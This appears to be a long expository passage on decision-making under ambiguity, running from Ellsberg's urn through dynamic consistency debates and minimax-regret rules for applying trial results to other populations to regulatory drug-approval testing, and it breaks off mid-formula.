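Many people choose red when yellow wins nothing and black when yellow also wins, so they take the known odds both times. No single probability distribution can explain this. Yellow adds the same amount to both bets in each version, so choosing red in one implies that red is more probable than black, and choosing black in the other implies the reverse. These choices violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*. If two bets pay the same on yellow, the size of that payment should not affect which bet is better.

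Economists call unknown odds *ambiguity* and a dislike of them *ambiguity aversion*. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 model, the bettor has a set of priors and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set. If every mix of black and yellow is possible, she ranks the bets by the last column of the table. This is Wald's minimax criterion, where the state is the contents of the urn and the risk is the chance of not winning.

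### The bettor changes her mind

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, analyse a version in which the bettor learns something before she chooses. Suppose a yellow ball wins. Someone looks at the ball and tells her whether it is yellow. If it is, she has won. If not, she chooses red or black, so her decision rule only has to specify a colour for the report "not yellow".

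| | 60 black, no yellow | 30 black, 30 yellow | No black, 60 yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of hearing "not yellow" | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance of winning beforehand, planning black | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Chance of winning beforehand, planning red | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Chance of winning after "not yellow" with black | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Chance of winning after "not yellow" with red | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

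Before the bettor learns anything about the ball, planning to choose black guarantees her a 2/3 chance of winning, while planning to choose red guarantees only 1/3. But once she hears "not yellow", her worst-case chance is 0 with black and 1/3 with red, so she switches to red. If she is going to switch, she wins only if the ball is red or yellow, which lowers her guaranteed chance beforehand from 2/3 to 1/3.

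She switches because the urn might contain no black balls. But 60 of the 90 balls in such an urn would be yellow, so she would have won two times in three without having to choose. Beforehand, these wins offset the bets on black that she would be certain to lose. Once she learns that the ball is not yellow, she stops counting those wins. The water authority had the same problem when it handled each test result separately.

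The conflict remains even if the bettor can toss a fair coin to choose between red and black. After "not yellow", the coin gives her a 1/2 chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so she would prefer it to red. But planning to toss it guarantees her only a 1/2 chance beforehand, compared with 2/3 if she plans to choose black. The conflict also remains if she minimises her maximum regret instead. Beforehand, she would plan to choose red with probability 1/2, which keeps her maximum regret at 1/6. After "not yellow", she would minimise her maximum regret by choosing red with probability 3/4, but planning to do so would raise the maximum regret calculated beforehand to 1/4.

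### Three attractive properties that conflict

*Consequentialism* is the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi defines it to mean that the bettor's current preferences do not depend on payoffs she has missed, events that did not occur or her own past actions.

Once the bettor learns that the ball is not yellow, both versions of the bet offer the same choice between a prize for red and a prize for black, whether or not yellow would have won. A consequentialist must therefore choose the same colour in both. If she is also dynamically consistent, she carries out her plans, so she must have planned that same colour in both. But a bettor who dislikes unknown odds plans red in one version and black in the other, so she cannot be both consequentialist and dynamically consistent.

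The same conflict arises outside urn problems. *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Georgalos, 2020) cites Ghirardato's 2002 theorem that, under some conventional assumptions, someone who satisfies both principles must maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' theorem. Siniscalchi concludes that a theorist can have any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and complete freedom in describing attitudes to ambiguity, or a little of each.

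### Returning to expected utility

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, would give up the aversion to unknown odds. They regard Ellsberg's choices as a mistake that people would regret once they saw its consequences. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet can often manipulate the odds, so it makes sense to avoid bets with unknown odds. People then carry this habit into the laboratory, where nobody is manipulating the odds.

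Al-Najjar and Weinstein give an example of a bettor who keeps to her plan. Suppose that yellow wins only if she first pays a fee of 0.3 of the prize. If she pays and plans to bet on black, her guaranteed expected return is 2/3 − 0.3, or about 0.37 of the prize. If she does not pay and plans to bet on red, it is about 0.33, so she pays. She then hears "not yellow". She can't recover the fee, and she faces the same choice as if she had never paid it. Yet she bets on black, when she would have bet on red had she not paid. They compare this to the familiar error of letting money already spent affect a decision.

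The comparison is a little unfair, because she is responding to a prize she might have won, not to the money she spent. She would also bet on black if someone had given her the chance of a yellow prize for free. But after "not yellow" that prize is lost too, and a consequentialist would object just as much to its influence on her choice.

Maximizing expected utility with a single prior removes the conflict, because the later choice always agrees with the plan. It also removes the bettor's reason for wanting known odds. If she gives each colour a probability of 1/3, she is indifferent between planning black, which wins two times in three whatever the urn contains, and planning red, which might win only one time in three. But she has no evidence for that prior, and she may not accept it if she wanted a guarantee because she lacked evidence.

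### Foreseeing the switch

Siniscalchi keeps consequentialism and lets the bettor be dynamically inconsistent, provided she knows she is. This approach, called *consistent planning*, goes back to the economist Robert Strotz, who advised that a person choose "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

In Siniscalchi (2011), *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, the bettor can accept a safe contract before she hears the report. It pays half the prize if the ball is not yellow and the full prize if it is. Its guaranteed expected return is 1/2, the value when the urn contains no yellow balls. A naive bettor turns it down because she plans to choose black, which guarantees an expected return of 2/3, but she then switches to red, which guarantees only 1/3. A bettor who foresees the switch compares 1/2 with 1/3 and accepts the contract.

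Foresight can also make her avoid information. Suppose she can choose her colour before or after hearing whether the ball is yellow. If she chooses before, she takes black and has a guarantee of 2/3, but she knows that she will take red if she waits. She therefore chooses before the report, even though it is free. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this an aversion to information and consider it absurd.

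Siniscalchi replies that choosing early also commits her to black, and that she gives up the information in exchange for this commitment. The information has no value in this example, because she wins on yellow whatever she chooses. He therefore changes the example so that the information has value. One ticket now wins on red or yellow, and the other wins only on black.

- If she must choose a ticket without a report, her best guarantee is 1/3, from the ticket for red or yellow.
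- If she can wait for the report and commit herself to a plan, she can take the black ticket after "not yellow" and the other ticket after "yellow". She then wins on black or yellow, with a guarantee of 2/3.
- If she can wait but cannot commit herself, she takes the ticket for red or yellow after either report, and her guarantee is 1/3 again.

The report would raise her guarantee by 1/3 if she could commit to a plan, but she can't, so she loses the whole gain. Siniscalchi points out that someone who can commit to any plan never loses by receiving information, since she can plan to ignore it.

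Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away her cigarettes, because she cannot argue herself out of a craving. They see no such excuse for the bettor, who could change the way she thinks about the urn. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should let her reconsider her preferences for as long as she likes and then accept the ones she settles on. This is a fair defence of a bettor who has reconsidered and still disagrees with her earlier self, but it doesn't help one who is unsure which of her two opinions to trust. Beforehand, she would pay up to a third of the prize to be committed to betting on black, but after hearing "not yellow" she would want to be released.

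### Updating so as to keep the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. Their bettor applies Bayes' theorem to only some of her priors, which she selects so that her original plan still looks best.

Their example, with the colours changed to match the urn above, uses a less extreme bettor who puts the probability of black between 1/4 and 5/12. Red still has probability 1/3. If she updates every prior after learning "not yellow", the probability of red lies between 4/9 and 4/7. Her lowest probability of winning is then 4/9 if she bets on red and 3/7 if she bets on black, so she chooses red. This breaks her plan to bet on black in the version where yellow wins. To keep that plan, she must discard every updated probability of red above 1/2. In the version where yellow wins nothing, she planned to bet on red and must discard every updated probability of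 red below 1/2.

Updating to exactly 1/2 would satisfy both requirements, but this solution fails if the bettor can also take a hedge that pays 19/36 of the prize whether the ball is red or black. The hedge does not change her best plan in either version. But to pass it up after the report "not yellow", she must put the probability of red at 19/36 or more when yellow wins nothing, and at 17/36 or less when yellow wins. These ranges do not overlap, even though the urn and the report are the same in both versions.

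Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that only facts should change beliefs. Siniscalchi defends Hanany and Klibanoff against the charge of irrationality because they deliberately let past plans influence later preferences. But he is also troubled that a bettor given the same information in two problems can perceive different amounts of ambiguity in them. The objection is convincing if the updated probabilities are supposed to be her opinions about the ball. The probabilities make more sense as a record of what she has committed to do, but then she still needs a reason to keep the commitment.

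Lim and Park's defence of minimax rules has the same weakness here, because the least favourable priors also change with what yellow pays. These priors give yellow a probability of at most 1/3 when yellow wins, and at least 1/3 when it wins nothing.

### Restricting the priors

In 2003, Epstein and Schneider proposed keeping both principles by restricting the set of priors. According to Siniscalchi, theirs is the most popular approach in applications. They require the set to be *rectangular*, which means any probability the set allows for a report can be combined with any probabilities it allows after that report.

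If the bettor considers every mix of black and yellow possible, her set of priors is not rectangular. She allows "yellow" any probability from 0 to 2/3, and she allows red, after "not yellow", any probability from 1/3 to 1. But these probabilities are linked, because red is certain after "not yellow" only if all 60 unknown balls are yellow. A rectangular set would also contain a prior in which yellow is impossible and red is certain after "not yellow". With that prior included, planning black guarantees nothing and planning red guarantees 1/3. A bettor with the rectangular set prefers red both before and after the report, so she never switches.

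The added prior implies that all 90 balls are red, but she knows that only 30 are. If she requires every prior to give red a probability of exactly 1/3, a rectangular set can contain only one prior. If y is the probability of yellow and c is the probability of red after learning "not yellow", the probability of red is (1 − y)c. This equals 1/3 for every combination of y and c that the set allows only if each has a single value. With Ellsberg's urn, she can therefore satisfy rectangularity only by including priors that contradict the known number of red balls or by using a single prior and maximizing expected utility.

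If the bettor were instead going to be told whether the ball was red, the restriction would not change her original set of priors. That set would already be rectangular, because red has probability 1/3 under every prior and black can have any probability after "not red". The approach works well when facts arrive in an order that matches the structure of the planner's uncertainty.

### Which contingencies did she plan for?

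Hill (2020) argues in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* that theorists have applied dynamic consistency to the wrong plans. His example is an investor in a company testing a drug. Like Ellsberg's bettor, she knows one probability, a 1/3 chance that the drug performs regularly, but not the separate chances of good and bad performance. After the trials she learns only that performance was not bad, and she changes her preferred investment. Hill asks whether she had planned for this news, since she might have expected the full results or no announcement at all.

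If she thought she might learn either nothing or whether performance was bad, her original choice was a plan for several contingencies. She can prefer one investment if she learns nothing and the other if she learns that performance was not bad. Her original preference then matches her preference in one of those contingencies, so she is not inconsistent in Hill's sense. Hill also finds that such a person refuses free information only if accepting it would spoil other information she expected to receive.

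This answer works well for an investor who is surprised by an announcement, but less well for the bettor at the urn, who knew exactly which two reports were possible. Hill proves that someone who correctly expects these reports, and satisfies his version of dynamic consistency, must have essentially rectangular beliefs, and so would not have Ellsberg's preferences in the first place. A statistician who writes down a decision rule lists the possible data sets in advance, so she is more like the bettor than the investor.

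### What people do in the laboratory

In *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment* (2009), Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort tested the dynamic problem on 90 people in Mannheim, using a bucket of 30 table tennis balls and a prize of 4 euros for each winning bet. Participants made both of Ellsberg's choices, then made them again for the case where they learned that the ball was not the colour common to both bets. The researchers excluded six people who were indifferent about at least one choice. Of the other 84, 46 were averse to ambiguity.

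| Principle kept | Participants averse to ambiguity |
|---|---|
| Consequentialism only | 35 |
| Dynamic consistency only | 6 |
| Neither | 5 |

Random answers would also have favoured consequentialism, because two of the four possible pairs of later choices satisfy it and only one satisfies dynamic consistency. But the ratio would have been about two to one, well short of 35 to 6. Twenty-nine of the 35 moved to the colour with the known number of balls, as the worst-case bettor does. Dominiak and colleagues published slightly different figures in 2012 but reached the same conclusion.

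These participants only imagined the report, but in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues gave 157 people in Rotterdam real information. Their bag held 100 odd and 100 even cards. Each half had 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, split in the same unknown proportion in both halves. Before the draw, participants could bet on blue for an odd card and yellow for an even one. This bet wins with exactly 67 of the 200 cards, because each extra blue card in one half means one fewer yellow card in the other. Once participants learned whether the card was odd or even, only one of the two colors could win, and its odds were unknown.

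Among the 51 people averse to ambiguity, 47 per cent violated dynamic consistency and 26 per cent violated consequentialism. The gap is smaller than in Mannheim, but many of the 51 had bet on red for both odd and even cards. That bet wins with 66 cards, one fewer than the hedge, and its odds are still known after the report, so these people had no reason to switch. The 22 who hedged give a better test. Seventeen switched to red after the report and four kept their plan. Nobody had told them they would choose again, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have foreseen the switch.

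Georgalos looked for foresight in the choices of 58 people. They divided tokens among three colours in 60 tasks, knowing that they could divide the remaining tokens again after learning one colour that had not come up. He fitted a statistical model of each type of planner to each person's choices. Expected utility described 28 people adequately. Among the other 30, 18 were best described as planners who foresee their later choices, nine as naive planners and three as planners who keep their original plan. Georgalos reports that 5 per cent of those who departed from expected utility were dynamically consistent, but three out of 30 is 10 per cent. Fourteen of the 30 preferred unknown odds. Whatever their attitude to ambiguity, only the 18 who foresee their later choices have a use for commitment, because the naive planners do not expect to change their minds and the three who keep their original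 plan do not need to be held to it.

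## Applying trial results to a different population

A health ministry often has to decide how to treat its own patients using a trial from another country. A bigger trial would reduce the sampling error, but it would not show how much the treatment's effect differs between the two places. Even unlimited trial data would leave a range of possible values for the effect on the ministry's patients, a problem economists call *partial identification*. The ministry knows the probabilities of different sampling errors but has none for the difference between the populations. Ellsberg's bettor was in a similar position, because she knew the number of red balls but had no probabilities for the mix of black and yellow.

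A planner can narrow the range by assuming that similar populations respond similarly. In *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (2021), Ishihara and Kitagawa combine studies from several places on this assumption to work out whether to give the antiviral drug remdesivir to different demographic groups. In *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021), Yata asks whether a school-building programme in Burkina Faso should expand. The education ministry had scored 293 villages, and the programme built schools in 132 of them, starting with the highest scores. Comparing villages just above and just below the cut-off shows the effect of a school there, but an expansion would reach villages further down the list. Yata therefore assumes a limit on how fast average enrolment can change with the score. For a plausible range of limits, the minimax-regret choice is not to build schools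 in the top fifth of the villages that missed out, because the gain in enrolment would not justify the cost.

### One trial and a limit on the difference

Let μ be the true effect in the trial population and τ the effect in the target population. The planner assumes that τ differs from μ by at most k. She has a normally distributed estimate of μ from the trial, with standard error σ, and chooses what share of the target population to treat. If τ is positive, her regret is τ times the share she leaves untreated. If τ is negative, her regret is |τ| times the share she treats.

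Suppose k is 2 and she knows that μ is exactly 1. Then τ could be anything from −1 to 3. Treating everyone risks a regret of up to 1, and treating nobody risks a regret of up to 3. If she treats a fraction a of the population, her largest possible regret is the larger of a and 3(1 − a). This is smallest at a = 3/4, where it equals 0.75. Manski derived the general formula, in which the fraction treated is the largest possible loss from treating nobody, divided by the sum of that loss and the largest possible loss from treating everyone.

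Wald's other criteria are of little use here. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that every decision rule is admissible, including one that treats everyone after a negative estimate and nobody after a positive one. For any μ between −2 and 2, τ could be positive or negative. If a second rule treated more people on average than the first at such a μ, it would do worse when τ was negative, and if it treated fewer, it would do worse when τ was positive. To dominate the first rule, it would therefore have to treat the same average share at every such μ, and with normally distributed estimates only the first rule itself does that. Plain minimax again keeps the status quo whatever the trial result.

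Minimax regret does use the trial, but it no longer picks out one rule. With k = 2 and σ = 1, no rule can keep its maximum expected regret below 1, because if μ is zero, τ could be 2 or −2 and the trial cannot distinguish the two. One rule with a maximum of 1 treats everyone after an estimate above 0.97, nobody after one below −0.97, and half of the population otherwise. Another increases the share treated smoothly with the estimate, and treats 79 per cent after an estimate of 1, where the first rule treats everyone. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when k is large enough relative to the standard error, infinitely many rules are optimal and all of them sometimes randomise or divide the population. They look for the one that does so least often, since a government may find it hard to give a policy to a random part of the population.

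### A worst case over a set of priors

A planner may have a reasonable prior for the trial effect and none for the difference between the populations. She can then use a set of priors, Γ, that agree about μ and disagree about τ. The *Γ-minimax* criterion judges a whole decision rule by its highest average risk over the set:

max_{π in Γ} Σ_θ π(θ) R(θ,δ)

If Γ contains one prior, the best rule is the Bayes rule for that prior, and if it contains every prior, the best rule is Wald's minimax rule. The *conditional Γ-minimax* criterion waits for the data y, updates every prior in the set by Bayes' theorem, and judges each action by its highest expected loss:

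max_{π in Γ} Σ_θ π(θ|y) L(θ,a)

Both criteria can use regret in place of loss, as they do below.

*Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) compares the two criteria using a simple set of priors. In every prior, the trial effect takes one of two opposite values with equal probability. Given the trial effect, τ can have any distribution over values within k of it. Suppose the two values are 1 and −1, with k = 2 and σ = 1. Then τ lies between −1 and 3 if the trial effect is 1, and between −3 and 1 if it is −1.

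Before the trial, only the average share that a rule treats matters. Call this share p when the trial effect is 1 and q when it is −1. The worst-case average regret is

½ max{3(1 − p), p} + ½ max{1 − q, 3q}

The first part is smallest at p = 3/4 and the second at q = 1/4, which makes the total 0.75. The planner can achieve this by treating 87 per cent after a positive estimate and 13 per cent after a negative one. If the trial effect is 1, the estimate is positive 84 per cent of the time, so the average share treated is 0.84 × 0.87 + 0.16 × 0.13 = 0.75.

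To see why no rule does better, suppose that when the trial effect is 1, τ is 3 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4, and that both values change sign when the trial effect is −1. The average value of τ is then zero whatever the estimate, so every rule has an average regret of 0.75.

After the trial, let P be the updated probability that the trial effect is 1. The worst expected regret from treating a share a is

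P max{3(1 − a), a} + (1 − P) max{1 − a, 3a}

If P is above one half, this falls as a rises from 1/4 to 3/4 and increases after that. The planner therefore treats 3/4 of people after any positive estimate and, by the same reasoning, 1/4 after any negative one. When the trial effect is 1, she treats 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.67 of people on average. Her worst-case average regret, evaluated before the trial, is 3 × 0.33, or about 0.99.

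| Treated after a positive estimate | Treated after a negative estimate | Worst case if Nature moves before the estimate | Worst case if Nature moves after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (conditional rule) | 25% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 87% (committed rule) | 13% | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.84 | 1.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The conditional rule also has a worse guarantee than following the sign of the estimate, which has a worst case of 0.84. It does poorly partly because the prior is artificial. The planner is certain that the trial effect is 1 or −1, so she treats only three quarters of people even after an estimate of 6.

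### When Nature moves

The last two columns of the table differ in what Nature, Wald's imaginary opponent, knows when it chooses τ. Under the Γ-minimax criterion, Nature chooses before the estimate appears, so its choice cannot depend on whether sampling error pushes the estimate up or down. If the trial effect is 1, Nature can set τ at 3, so that the planner loses by treating too few people, or at −1, so that she loses by treating too many. Under the committed rule, either choice gives an average regret of 0.75.

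Under the conditional criterion, Nature chooses τ after seeing the estimate. If the estimate is positive and the planner treats 87 per cent of the population, Nature sets τ at −1. If sampling error makes the estimate negative and she treats only 13 per cent, Nature sets τ at 3. She then always faces the value that produces more regret, and the worst-case average regret of the committed rule rises from 0.75 to 1.14.

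The committed planner has a good argument here. The effect in her own population does not depend on which patients entered a trial abroad. Given the trial effect, the trial's sampling error carries no further information about τ, and Nature could not adjust τ to it. The conditional planner can answer that she doesn't believe in any such adjustment. She has one estimate and no probabilities for τ within its range, so she considers the worst distribution for the choice she has to make now. After an estimate of 1, that worst case is 1.07 if she keeps to 87 per cent and 0.93 if she switches to 75 per cent, so without commitment she will switch.

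In this framework, the two criteria agree only if k is at most 1, so that τ has the same sign as the trial effect. The decision under both then depends only on the sign of the estimate.

### Why both planners divide the population

A Bayesian with one prior never needs to randomise, because the expected loss from a mixture of two actions lies between the expected losses from each. But a mixture can have a smaller worst-case loss than either action, because the loss from treating everyone is largest when τ is −1 and the loss from treating nobody is largest when τ is 3. This remains true after the estimate is known, because the trial cannot determine the sign of τ. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues stress that judging actions after seeing the data is therefore no reason to exclude randomised rules.

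Randomising helps only if Nature has to choose the effect in the new population before the die lands. Suppose the planner knows the trial effect is 1 and treats everyone with probability 3/4. If Nature chooses after the die lands, the planner's regret is 1 when everyone is treated and 3 when no one is, so her expected regret is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. Treating everyone for certain would reduce it to 1.

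Sampling error can also replace deliberate randomising for the committed planner. If σ is 1.48 or more, the estimate has the wrong sign often enough when the trial effect is −1 or 1 that her best rule simply follows the sign and treats everyone or no one. Even with σ = 1, a rule without randomising can reach 0.75 by following the sign of an estimate more than about 0.64 away from zero and going against the sign of a smaller one. This rule has the same average regret in every state as the rule that treats 87 or 13 per cent, though most ministries would be reluctant to explain it to the public.

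Once σ is below 1.48, adding patients to the trial also stops improving the committed planner's worst case, which stays at 0.75. The conditional planner's worst case falls from 0.99 to 0.78 if the trial is four times as large, and approaches 0.75 as sampling error disappears. The committed planner would therefore place no value on the larger trial, although it would reduce her regret in some states.

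### Two studies that disagree

Lim and Park use Yata's result to construct a case with two studies, each with a standard error of 1. The effect in the "distant" study's population may differ from the target effect by up to 2, and the effect in the "close" study's population may differ by up to 1. The planner has no prior and must decide whether to introduce a policy.

The minimax-regret rule follows the sign of the close study's estimate and ignores the distant study. If she uses only the close study, her expected regret is highest when the effect there is about 0.13 and the target effect is 1.13, the largest value consistent with that close-study effect. The close study then gives a negative estimate about 45 per cent of the time, so her expected regret is 1.13 × 0.45, or about 0.51. It is the same when both effects have the opposite sign. In either state, the effect in the distant population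 could be zero, because zero is within 2 of both 1.13 and −1.13. The distant study would then have the same distribution in both states and could not help her tell them apart, so no rule that uses it can bring her maximum expected regret below about 0.51.

Now suppose that the distant study gives an estimate of 5 and the close study an estimate of −0.05. The rule rejects the policy.

Lim and Park argue that most people who analysed these data would adopt it. Even if the distant study overstates the target effect by the full 2 units, the lower end of a 95 per cent interval is 5 − 1.96 − 2 = 1.04. The close study is consistent with any target effect from about −3 to 2.9, so it does not rule out a positive one. Their least-favourable-posterior test, which they also applied to Stoye's rule, supports the same conclusion. Under every least favourable prior, the target effect is either 1.13 or −1.13,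 so the effect in the distant population is at most 3.13, and the estimate of 5 is nearly two standard errors above that. Lim and Park conclude that the rule is not credible unless something binds the planner to it.

If the limits on the differences are right, the data strongly favour adoption, being about 31 times as probable under the best-fitting positive target effect as under any effect of zero or less. But the two estimates differ by 5.05, while the limits allow the true effects to differ by at most 3. Sampling error would produce a gap this large at most 7 per cent of the time if the limits are right. A planner might reasonably suspect that the limit of 2 for the distant study was too small. If it were 4, the lower end of her interval would be −0.96, and the distant study alone would no longer show that the policy works.

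### What a defender of the guarantee can say

A defender of the minimax-regret rule can point out that it was never guaranteed to give a good decision for every pair of estimates. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of this literature for applied economists, says that the guarantee applies to the procedure for producing recommendations, not to the recommendation from a particular sample. Expected regret is an average over all possible samples, and in most of them the two studies do not conflict like this. A researcher who is still designing a study has to judge it by such an average because she has no results yet.

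This answer suits the designer better than the planner in the example, who may have found both studies already published. Opocher also concedes that the data may rule out the state that made the rule optimal, which could weaken the case for the rule. He suggests taking the worst case only over the states that remain possible. With normally distributed errors, however, no estimate rules out any state, so the planner would have to decide how improbable a state must be before she ignores it.

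A better defence is to change the rule slightly before seeing the data. Suppose the planner follows the close study unless the distant study's estimate is above 3.96 or below −3.96, in which case she follows the distant one. Beyond those values, the distant study's 95 per cent interval excludes zero even when widened to allow for the possible difference of 2. The change raises the maximum expected regret only from about 0.5066 to 0.5072. If the effects in the distant, close and target populations are 4, 1 and 2, it cuts the expected regret from 0.32 to 0.15. The new rule adopts the policy when the distant study's estimate is 5 and the close study's is −0.05.

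As with Stoye's rule, the planner can therefore avoid the objectionable decision and still judge whole rules in advance. She only has to accept a maximum regret about 0.1 per cent above the lowest possible. The example is strong evidence against following the exact minimax-regret rule, but only weak evidence against ex ante evaluation.

### Lim's Γ*-minimax criterion

In *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (February 2026), Lim proposed a way to judge whole rules in advance that always agrees with the conditional criterion. Γ-minimax combines each prior with the probabilities of the data in each state. *Γ\*-minimax* instead starts from the overall probability of each data set, then allows any choice from the set of updated priors, made separately for each data set. The resulting set of joint probabilities is rectangular, the property that Epstein and Schneider required of the bettor's priors.

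The last column of the table gives the Γ*-minimax values for the trial example. The conditional rule has the lowest value, 0.99. Before the trial, a planner who uses this criterion chooses to treat 75 or 25 per cent, and the planner still wants to do so afterwards.

The construction requires every prior in the set to give the data the same overall distribution. This holds in the trial example because the priors all assign the same distribution to the trial effect, and the estimate depends only on that effect. Lim argues that the requirement is natural because, if data could show that one prior in the set was better than another, the planner should have had an opinion about them from the start.

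Making the urn bettor's priors rectangular could add a prior that contradicted the known number of red balls. Lim shows that this does not happen if the planner has one prior for everything the data can reveal and a separate set of beliefs for each range that the data leave open. Averaging her updated sets over the data then gives back her original set, so a rule that ignores the data, such as treating half of the population in the table, has the same worst case under both criteria. Lim also proves that in this case a more informative study is never worth less to the planner, so she would not pay to avoid free information as the bettor might.

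The condition can fail if she has beliefs that connect the ranges. Suppose she also believes that the target effect averages zero over the two possible trial effects. After a positive estimate, Γ*-minimax would let Nature set the target effect at 3 if the trial effect is 1 and at −3 if it is −1. After a negative estimate, it would let Nature set the target effect at −1 if the trial effect is 1 and at 1 if it is −1. Each pair averages zero under her prior. But the estimate is usually positive when the trial effect is 1 and usually negative when it is −1, so the target effect would average about 1.37 overall, and the criterion would be protecting her against something she had ruled out.

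Where the condition holds, Lim regards the extra caution as legitimate because no data could contradict it. The trial reveals only μ, so it cannot show whether τ depends on sampling error. But a planner can have good reasons for beliefs that her data cannot test, and she knows of no way that sampling error in a foreign trial could affect her own patients. If she gives up the belief that τ does not depend on sampling error, she loses the guarantee of 0.75 that it made possible. A planner who allows every prior, as in the example with two studies, cannot use Lim's criterion, because those priors assign different probabilities to the data.

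### Lim and Park's criteria

Lim and Park extend the idea to planners who don't update a set of priors. The planner needs a probability m(y) for each data set y, and a set Q(y) of beliefs about the state that she expects to use if y appears. She then chooses the rule with the lowest value of

Σ_y m(y) max_{π in Q(y)} Σ_θ π(θ) L(θ,δ(y))

where L can be loss or regret. The maximum is now inside the sum, so the planner can minimise the term for each data set separately, as a Bayesian does, and her rule is still best by her own standard when the data arrive. In Siniscalchi's terms, she is a consistent planner.

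Q(y) can be constructed without a prior. For example, it can contain every distribution over a confidence interval, which leads to the rule that Lim and Park recommended for the Saudi data. They think m(y) is easier to specify than a prior over states. A development economist may have a good idea of what results cash-transfer studies usually produce, but no opinion about how likely each possible joint distribution of outcomes with and without the transfer is.

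They derive the version for loss from three axioms about the planner's preferences.

- When payoffs depend only on the data, she maximises expected utility with a single probability distribution, which gives every data set some probability.
- If two rules differ only in what they do after one data set, her ranking of them does not depend on what they both do after the others.
- Once the data are fixed, she judges actions by their lowest expected utility over a set of beliefs, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's model.

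The version for regret needs more axioms because an action's regret depends on what else is available, so adding an option that nobody chooses can change which of the others is best. Lim and Park take most of these axioms from Stoye. Under one of them, adding an option can't change the choice among the others if, in every state, at least one of the others is at least as good as the new option. Under another, a mixture of two acceptable options is also acceptable. Lim and Park also require that each data set be treated separately and that, when payoffs depend only on the data, adding options never change the choice among the existing ones.

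Accepting the second axiom in the list means assuming an answer to most of the dispute. The water authority violated the axiom when it changed its response to a negative test because of news about the mayor. A critic of Wald will think the authority was wrong to do so, but anyone who wants to minimize the maximum risk has to reject the axiom.

The planner also gives up Wald's principle that only a rule's risk in each state matters. In every state of the trial example, the rule that treats 87 or 13 per cent has the same risk as the odd rule that goes against small estimates. But in the last column of the table, the odd rule would score 1.50 and the other 1.14, because treating everyone or nobody scores worse when the worst case is chosen after the estimate.

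She gains little from m(y), which does not affect her decision if she can choose any rule. Her decision depends on Q(y), and the axioms barely restrict how she chooses it. The factory buyer who waited for each sample and then ignored it could satisfy all the axioms for regret. A planner who rejects the policy after estimates of 5 and −0.05 could also satisfy them, if her Q(y) contains only an updated least favourable prior. A rule can therefore be dynamically consistent without being sensible, and Lim and Park's case depends on whether confidence sets are a good choice for Q(y).

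In the example with two studies, a confidence set gives the decision that Lim and Park wanted. Combining the two 95 per cent intervals leaves target effects from 1.04 to 2.91, so adopting the policy has no regret anywhere in the set. When the combined interval includes zero, the planner adopts the policy if the interval's midpoint is positive. The distant study then affects the midpoint whenever the two estimates differ by more than 1, even if its evidence is weak. For example, after estimates of 2 and −0.2, the combined interval runs from −1.96 to 2.76 and she adopts the policy. The maximum expected regret of this rule is about 0.63, compared with 0.51 for a planner who bases her decision on the distant study only when that study's own interval excludes zero.

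## Approving a new drug

A drug regulator announces its standard of evidence, and companies know that standard before they decide which drugs to test. The standard therefore affects which drugs the regulator has to judge as well as what it decides about them. This makes the regulator's problem less fixed than that of a ministry interpreting a trial from abroad, because the ministry's interpretation does not change the treatment's effect.

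### What a limit on false positives achieves

*Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes the usual standard. Before a conventional trial, the company fixes a criterion for success, almost always one that keeps the chance of a false positive across all the trial's primary and secondary questions at or below 2.5 per cent. With a single question, the estimated benefit must be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. The company also chooses a sample large enough to give the trial 80 or 90 per cent power. Success does not guarantee approval, since the agency also considers safety and other evidence, but the calculations below treat success and approval as the same.

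If companies test 1,000 useless drugs once each, and each has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, about 25 will pass. If the regulator required two independent successes, fewer than one would pass on average. But a company that can try again has a better chance than 2.5 per cent. If it runs 28 trials of the same useless drug, it is more likely than not to have at least one success. Asking many questions in one trial also raises the chance. With ten independent questions, each tested at 2.5 per cent, a useless drug succeeds on at least one of them 22 per cent of the time, so the agency wants the limit to cover all the questions together.

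The share of approvals that are mistakes depends not only on the limit but also on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drugs work and the trials have 90 per cent power. The regulator approves 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones. If only ten of the 1,000 work, it approves nine good drugs and about 25 useless ones. The factory buyer had the same problem with her rejected lots, but she had little control over the mix of lots she received.

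### Why a company would not test a useless drug

In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) models approval as a game between a regulator and a company, and argues that the regulator's choice of test can change the mix of drugs that companies put forward.

1. The regulator announces a test and commits itself to following the result.
2. The company learns how good its drug is. The regulator cannot observe this.
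3. The company decides whether to pay for a trial.
4. If there is a trial, both sides see the data, and the regulator approves or rejects the drug as the test requires.

A company that knows its drug is useless, and cares only about its average profit, runs the trial only if

chance of false approval × profit from approval > cost of the trial

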